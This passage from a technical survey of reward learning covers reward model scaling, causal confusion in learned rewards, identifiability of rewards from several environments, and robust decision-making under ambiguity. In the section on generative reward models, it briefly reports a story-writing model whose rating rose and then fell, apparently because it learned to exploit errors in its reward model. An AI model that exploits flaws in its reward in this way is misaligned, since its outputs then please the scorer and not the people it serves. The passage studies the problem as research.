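Double descent may also matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, that theory does not predict it when training includes suitable regularisation, and that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. Evidence from reinforcement learning fits this view, although neither of the following studies involves learning a reward. In *On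 Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (2023), the error in estimated state values peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of distinct visited states, and a stronger penalty on squared weights flattens the peak. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary signs of double descent in policies over the course of training.

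### Evidence from large reward models

Most evidence about how the size of a neural reward affects its performance comes from reward models, which learn from comparisons between two outputs instead of from demonstrations. In *SoliReward* (2025), a study of rewards for video generation, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on kinds of video unlike the training data, and by much less on familiar kinds. Going to 14 billion added little, possibly because there was too little data for a model of that size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier findings that optimising a larger reward model gives better results when they are scored by a separate reference model.

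In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the effect of reward model size most directly. They trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to read two stories and pick the better one, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter reference model that had been trained on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. They then used these reward models to train other language models to write stories, which the reference model rated. Among the reward models that answer without reasoning first, larger ones produced writers whose stories were rated higher, even when the reward model was larger than the writer.

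Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons predicted usefulness poorly, though. Reward models that reason before they answer were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced writers with a lower peak rating. In one run with 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued, probably because the writer learned to exploit errors in the reward. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower peak ratings. The ratings also depend on the reference model, which matched the Reddit ranking on 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

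These studies suggest that a large reward model need not overfit, but they don't isolate the effect of a larger class. All of the reward models in Raychev and colleagues' study began as pretrained language models, and a larger one has usually learned more about stories before it is trained on any comparisons. It therefore has a better prior as well as a larger class. A network trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations doesn't have this advantage.

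### High accuracy from the wrong features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that neural rewards trained from scratch could predict comparisons very well and still produce terrible behaviour. They generated trajectories with varying amounts of random noise, used a known reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, and fitted a network to 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained a simulated robot to maximise the learned reward.

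| | Reaching a target | Feeding a patient | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training comparisons | 95.4% | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success with learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success with true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the failure was not due to poor optimisation. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth, instead of one close to zero. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed accompanied success slightly more often than not, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

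The problem is closer to ambiguity, because the signed distance and the correct distance rank nearly all the recorded trajectories the same way. The near-copy feature in the two rooms likewise barely differed from a shaping term, but that was due to how the environment works, whereas here the cause is which trajectories the data contain. This was not overfitting in the usual sense, since test accuracy was about as high as training accuracy. Overfitting shows up in held-out comparisons and shrinks with more of the same data, while a misleading correlation may do neither. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6 to 60 per cent, but success at reaching only from 4 to 10 per cent.

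Using a larger network did not reliably improve the learned reward. Tien and colleagues measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance that ignores shaping. A network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer than one with layers of 128 and 64 units on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states the robot reached when it optimised the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). Larger networks did worse with 780 comparisons, and results improved steadily with size only on the feeding task with the most data.

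A preference for simplicity may not help either. In the feeding task, the wrong reward is simpler than the right one because a signed distance gives a straight line, while the correct distance has a kink at the mouth.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped more. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, that the reward could use. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the true reward also needs the misleading input. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, hiding a relevant input, the information about where the food had gone, reduced success from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

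*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) later makes the same diagnosis and calls the problem reward confusion. It relates the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can mistake running right for the goal.

### Using language to say what matters

A penalty can reduce ambiguity if it brings in information that the demonstrations lack. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, obtain this information from spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward network for any change in its output:

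loss = misfit to the demonstrations + weight × average change in reward from disturbing irrelevant numbers.

The network can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters. A hard restriction would instead set all the numbers marked irrelevant to zero.

In simulation, a network that received the same instructions but no relevance marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the penalized network to rank trajectories equally well. With perfect marks, the hard restriction also beat the network without marks. With marks from the language model, the hard restriction did poorly, especially as demonstrations increased, probably because it had deleted information that the reward needed. The penalty remained effective with these imperfect marks. This is good evidence for using a soft penalty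 rather than a smaller class when the designer's knowledge of the features is unreliable.

When instructions were vague, leaving out either the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"), only 53 per cent of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant really were, compared with 79 per cent when instructions were clear. Hwang and colleagues raised the figure for vague instructions to 71 per cent by having a second language model compare each demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction.

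They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, from two experts who guided the arm by hand. When each learned reward was used to pick the best of a set of test trajectories, the penalty reduced the loss in true reward by 45 per cent compared with the network without marks, and by 59 per cent when the marks were perfect. Part of the gain comes from less overfitting, since the network has fewer ways to fit the quirks of a few demonstrations. The rest comes from less ambiguity, because when a demonstration keeps away from both the laptop and the table, only the instruction shows which one the person had in mind.

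## Demonstrations from several environments, and the ambiguity that remains

Moving the laptop and watching the person again can show which of two explanations is right, as can an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop." Demonstrations from several environments can therefore identify a reward within a class that is too rich for demonstrations from any one of them.

### What a second environment adds

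In the two-room example, suppose again that the demonstrator's true weights are 1 on being in B, −0.5 on crossing and 0.5 on staying in A. With γ = 0.9 and the door open, weights of 0.47, −0.75 and 0 explain its behaviour equally well. The table gives the chance that each set of weights predicts of the demonstrator crossing, or of it trying the door when it is locked.

| | True weights, in A | True weights, in B | Other weights, in A | Other weights, in B |
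|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, door open | 47% | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| γ = 0.5, door open | 35% | 29% | 39% | 26% |
| Door locked | 27% | 38% | 32% | 32% |

The two sets of weights differ by a multiple of the unidentified direction. At γ = 0.9, later rewards exactly cancel the immediate effect of this difference. A second demonstrator with the same reward but γ = 0.5 discounts later rewards too heavily for them to cancel it, so the difference shows in its behaviour. Adding its demonstrations therefore identifies all three weights.

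*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank condition for two demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. Let M₁ and M₂ be the shaping matrices of the two environments. A change δ in the weights is invisible in both exactly when Φδ = M₁v₁ and Φδ = M₂v₂ for some v₁ and v₂. One builds a matrix with [M₁, M₂, 0] as its upper rows and [M₁, 0, Φ] as its lower rows, and then

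number of unidentified directions = d + 2|S| − rank.

In the two rooms the rank is 7, so the number is 3 + 4 − 7 = 0. If the class can express a constant, the number is at least 1, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. For the class of all rewards r(s,a), the condition simplifies to the matrix [M₁, M₂] having rank 2|S| − 1. Two environments can therefore identify a reward up to a constant even in the largest class, whereas a single environment leaves |S| directions unidentified.

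According to the paper, a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. This is true if the smaller set is a subset of the larger one, but a smaller number of features d is not enough by itself. For example, the pair "in B" and "ending in B" fails the test in one environment, while two discount factors identify all four rewards in the two rooms up to a constant.

In experiments, the condition held for 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a 10 by 10 grid where moves did not go as intended 40 per cent of the time for one demonstrator and 20 per cent for the other, and the learner recovered the reward up to a constant. The method also worked when the two demonstrators had the same amount of noise but different discount factors. The learner knew the demonstrators' exact policies, so these tests do not show how much data the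 method needs.

Varying the discount factor alone identifies a reward in the full class up to a constant, but only under the condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from a single demonstrator. The chessboard piece that has to move at every step fails this condition, so its moves don't show which colour it prefers, whatever its discount factor.

### Variables the demonstrator cannot influence

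Some ambiguity remains however many environments are used. The same paper proves that no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant, if part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, evolves independently of both the actions and the rest of the state. For example, if a sailor receives a bonus of 5 whenever the wind blows from the north, the bonus has no effect on behaviour, because nothing the sailor does changes how often that happens.

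This ambiguity does not affect which behaviour is optimal as long as the agent cannot control the variable, though it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the sailor likes the north wind. On a grid with 100 cells and four wind directions, the reward remained unidentified however many demonstrators the learner observed. But after four demonstrators with different wind distributions, observing another added no information, and the learned reward led to optimal behaviour under a wind distribution that the learner had not seen.

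The paper's second example models a firm that decides each year how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity. Data from two firms that faced different amounts of randomness gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 required, which left 248 unidentified directions. The learned reward still predicted the behaviour of a third firm whose productivity varied much more. When the reward class had only three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment), the rank was 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, so behaviour identified all three weights.

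That result looks fragile, though. In the model, next year's capital is the sum of the second and third features, and this year's capital is a multiple of the second. Shaping with v equal to capital therefore adds the same combination of these two features to both firms' rewards, so behaviour should determine only one combination of the two weights. The rank is presumably full only because rounding capital to 20 levels breaks the exact relation. A singular value close to zero would reveal the problem, and a second firm with a different discount factor would solve it.

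### How different the environments have to be

If the second demonstrator in the two rooms has a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, the rank is still 7, so the class passes the test, but the two sets of weights predict behaviour that differs by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even if the first demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly, the second would have to make over a million decisions for the difference to reach two standard errors. With a discount factor of 0.5 it takes about 1,000 decisions, and with a locked door about 300.

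*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this fails badly. The demonstrators receive a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, they have a tiny effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The exact opposite of the true reward then explains both demonstrators' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarding state, the learned reward makes it try to leave.

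They replace the rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping rewards of each environment form a subspace, and the principal angles between two subspaces generalise the angle between two lines or planes. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant reward. The second smallest is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. For the full reward class, they prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

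misfit / (constant × sin²(θ/2)),

where the misfit is how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal behaviour under the learned reward, and θ is the second smallest angle. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound four times as large. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is more than a trillion times the misfit, so it is only useful for comparing environments with each other.

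They tested the theory on a grid with two demonstrators, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Each provided between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the angle larger and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. They also improved the reward's transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had changed places.

Similar environments have an advantage too, because a reward learned in just one environment transfers to another if the largest principal angle between them is small. A designer who only needs a robot to work in a slightly different kitchen may not need a second set of demonstrations.

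### Choosing the environments

If the designer can choose the environments, a few may be enough. Amin and Singh start with an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely, a perfectly optimal agent, and a reward that depends only on the state. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The choice shows which state the agent prefers, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter can find the worst state the same way. In every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent of the reward's range, this takes about 20 environments.

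Most experimenters can choose only from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. Amin and Singh propose choosing the one that is guaranteed to exclude the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy rule excludes nearly as much as the best possible strategy if it can use a logarithmic factor more environments.

The test used a 10 by 10 maze in which one cell had a reward of 10 and five cells had a reward of 1. The comparison was a standard method run in single mazes with many settings of its sparsity penalty. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the estimated reward was off by more than 5 in some cell. An agent that always walks to the big reward may not reveal that the small ones exist. If the experimenter adds walls that make the big reward a long walk and leave a small one close by, the agent may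 go to the small one, which gives information about their relative sizes.

Villin and colleagues extend the idea to soft-optimal demonstrators and linear classes. Their method tracks how much information the demonstrations have given about each direction in weight space, then collects the next demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about directions still poorly known. In theory, the method must first cycle through all the environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward. After that, its worst loss over the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. The rate depends on the number of identifiable directions, not on the number of environments.

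They tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Without the initial cycle, it learned as good a reward from 20 trajectories as visiting the mazes in turn did from 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

In another experiment, the learner received 100 trajectories from a set of 10 random environments, and the experimenters then measured its largest loss over 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which the environments all differed from each other about equally and one in which some were much more alike than others. The table gives the loss in hundredths of a unit of reward.

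| | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments visited in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments mattered far more than choosing them well when the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. Choosing well also helped a lot when some differed more than others. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the cloned policy transferred better than the learned reward. A learned reward's usual advantage in transfer may therefore disappear if the reward class is rich and the demonstrations aren't varied.

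Villin and colleagues also prove that no amount of data can remove part of the loss in an environment outside the training set. This part comes from directions that affect behaviour in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal. Only adding a different environment to the training set, or removing features from the reward class, can reduce it.

Other agents can take the place of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger who sets patrols and a poacher who chooses where to hunt. If the patrols never change, the ranger can learn only five numbers from the poacher's choices among six sites, the log-odds of each other site relative to the first. A reward with eight weights can't be recovered from these, however many hunts the ranger observes. In general, recovery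 is impossible if the number of follower actions minus one is less than d, the number of reward weights.

The paper proves that in some games, a leader who has seen responses to only one strategy cannot get its loss below a fixed level with probability above one half, even with unlimited data. A leader who varies the strategy can reduce its loss to the order of d/√K after K responses, where d is the number of weights, and no method can do better than √(d/K) in the worst case. In a simulated anti-poaching task, choosing patrols for the information they would give worked about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some alternatives had the advantage of observing the players' equilibrium behaviour.

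### Testing a learned reward in a changed environment

A designer can use the same reasoning to test a learned reward. The designer changes the environment, computes the soft-optimal policy for that reward under the new transition probabilities, and compares the policy with the demonstrator's behaviour in the new environment. The reward has to stay fixed, because refitting it to the new behaviour would hide any error.

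In the two rooms, the reward from the class with the features "in B" and "crossing" fits perfectly at γ = 0.9 with the door open, but fails this test when someone locks the door. If the designer then fits both environments together, the two-feature class can't reproduce all the choice probabilities, but the three-feature class can.

How much the test reveals depends on the change chosen. A demonstrator with γ = 0.89, for example, would behave almost exactly as the wrong reward predicts. Before collecting data, the designer should therefore take several rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well, ideally from a larger class than the one under test, compute what each predicts in every available environment, and choose the environment where the predictions differ most.

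Another rank test from the paper on multiple experts helps to narrow down why a prediction failed. It compares the number of unidentified directions with and without the new environment. If the numbers are equal, every reward in the class that explains the old behaviour must also predict the new behaviour correctly, so ambiguity can't explain the failure. Apart from sampling error, the likely causes are then a missing feature, a wrong model of how the demonstrator plans, or a change in what the demonstrator wants. If the new environment lowers the number, the class may still be adequate, and the method may have picked the wrong reward from it.

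### Reporting every reward that fits

When no further environment is available, the designer can report all the rewards that explain the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, instead of breaking the tie with a penalty or a prior. For a linear class and a soft-optimal demonstrator whose policy is known, this set consists of one fitting reward plus any combination of the unidentified directions, within whatever limits the designer puts on the weights. In the two-room example, it is a line segment.

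For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the feasible set contains every reward under which no policy beats the demonstrator's. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, point out that with linear rewards the set can contain only the zero reward, which happens when no weighted sum of the features separates the demonstrator's actions from those it rejected. This result is a useful warning that the class contains no reward worth learning from this behaviour.

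They also prove that the number of samples needed to learn the whole set grows in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a few features, the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner can query the demonstrator's action in any state. Intuitively, the action in a single state can exclude a large part of the class, and the learner can't determine whether it does without querying that state. For a driver in a city with a million junctions, learning the set would still take something like a million queries, even with only ten features. If the policy is known in advance, the number of samples needed no longer depends on the number of states, so the difficulty lies in learning the policy.

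Even a correctly learned set can be hard to use. It contains infinitely many rewards, so an algorithm can't list them. The set accurately reflects what the data leave open, but the designer can't tell from it what to do next.

### Scoring rewards by compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring one reward at a time instead. The score is the value of the best policy under that reward minus the value of the demonstrator's policy. A score of zero means the reward belongs to the feasible set, and a small score means it nearly does.

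They illustrate this with someone who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a soup at −1, and therefore always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup is almost right, but the feasible set excludes it, just as it excludes a reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup. The first reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 2.

Estimating the score takes far less data than estimating the set because the score depends on the demonstrator only through an average. For linear rewards, this average can be computed from the demonstrator's feature totals, so the number of demonstrations required grows with d and not with the number of states. The learner also has to explore the environment to find out what the best policy could achieve. If the transition probabilities are also linear in the features, the amount of exploration required doesn't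 depend on the number of states either. These guarantees are theoretical, and Lazzati and colleagues did not test them in experiments.

The score can't resolve ambiguity. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it gets the person's opinion of cake and soup backwards. Someone who only eats muffins doesn't reveal how they compare cake and soup. The designer also has to supply the rewards to be scored and a threshold for accepting them. The rewards need to be similar in size, because dividing a reward by 10 divides its score by 10.

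### Choosing robustly for a stated use

A designer who knows how a learned reward will be used may not need to identify the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent a use as a set of possible choices, with a loss for each choice under each reward. The choice could be a policy for a new environment, a numerical prediction or a reward. Their method picks the choice whose largest loss over the feasible set of rewards is smallest. That loss measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for this use, and if it is too high, the designer knows that more data are needed before acting.

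To estimate a single number, such as how much more reward one policy earns than another, the method finds the smallest and largest values that any feasible reward allows and reports the midpoint. In one simulation, Alice, a simulated person, assigned values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three objects on a road, and the learner had to estimate how much she preferred one driving policy to another. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible rewards allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. The method reported 0.2, which could have been wrong by up to 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

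Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers comparisons of this kind, but other uses may lead to harder optimisation problems. The approach also gives up performance in likely cases to protect against the worst one. If the worst reward in the set is implausible, a Bayesian average over the set would usually do better, but it requires a prior that the designer trusts.

The answer also depends on how rich the class is. Suppose the designer has observed the demonstrator in the two rooms only at γ = 0.9 and wants to predict how often it will try the door when locked into B. If the weights in the three-feature class must lie between −1 and 1, the feasible rewards give predictions between 27 and 38 per cent. The robust prediction is 32 per cent, with a possible error of about 5 percentage points. If the weights may lie between −2 and 2, the range widens to between 15 and 49 per cent. In the two-feature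 class only one reward fits, and it also predicts 32 per cent, so the range is a single value that excludes the true 38 per cent. Adding demonstrations at γ = 0.5 narrows the three-feature range to the true value.
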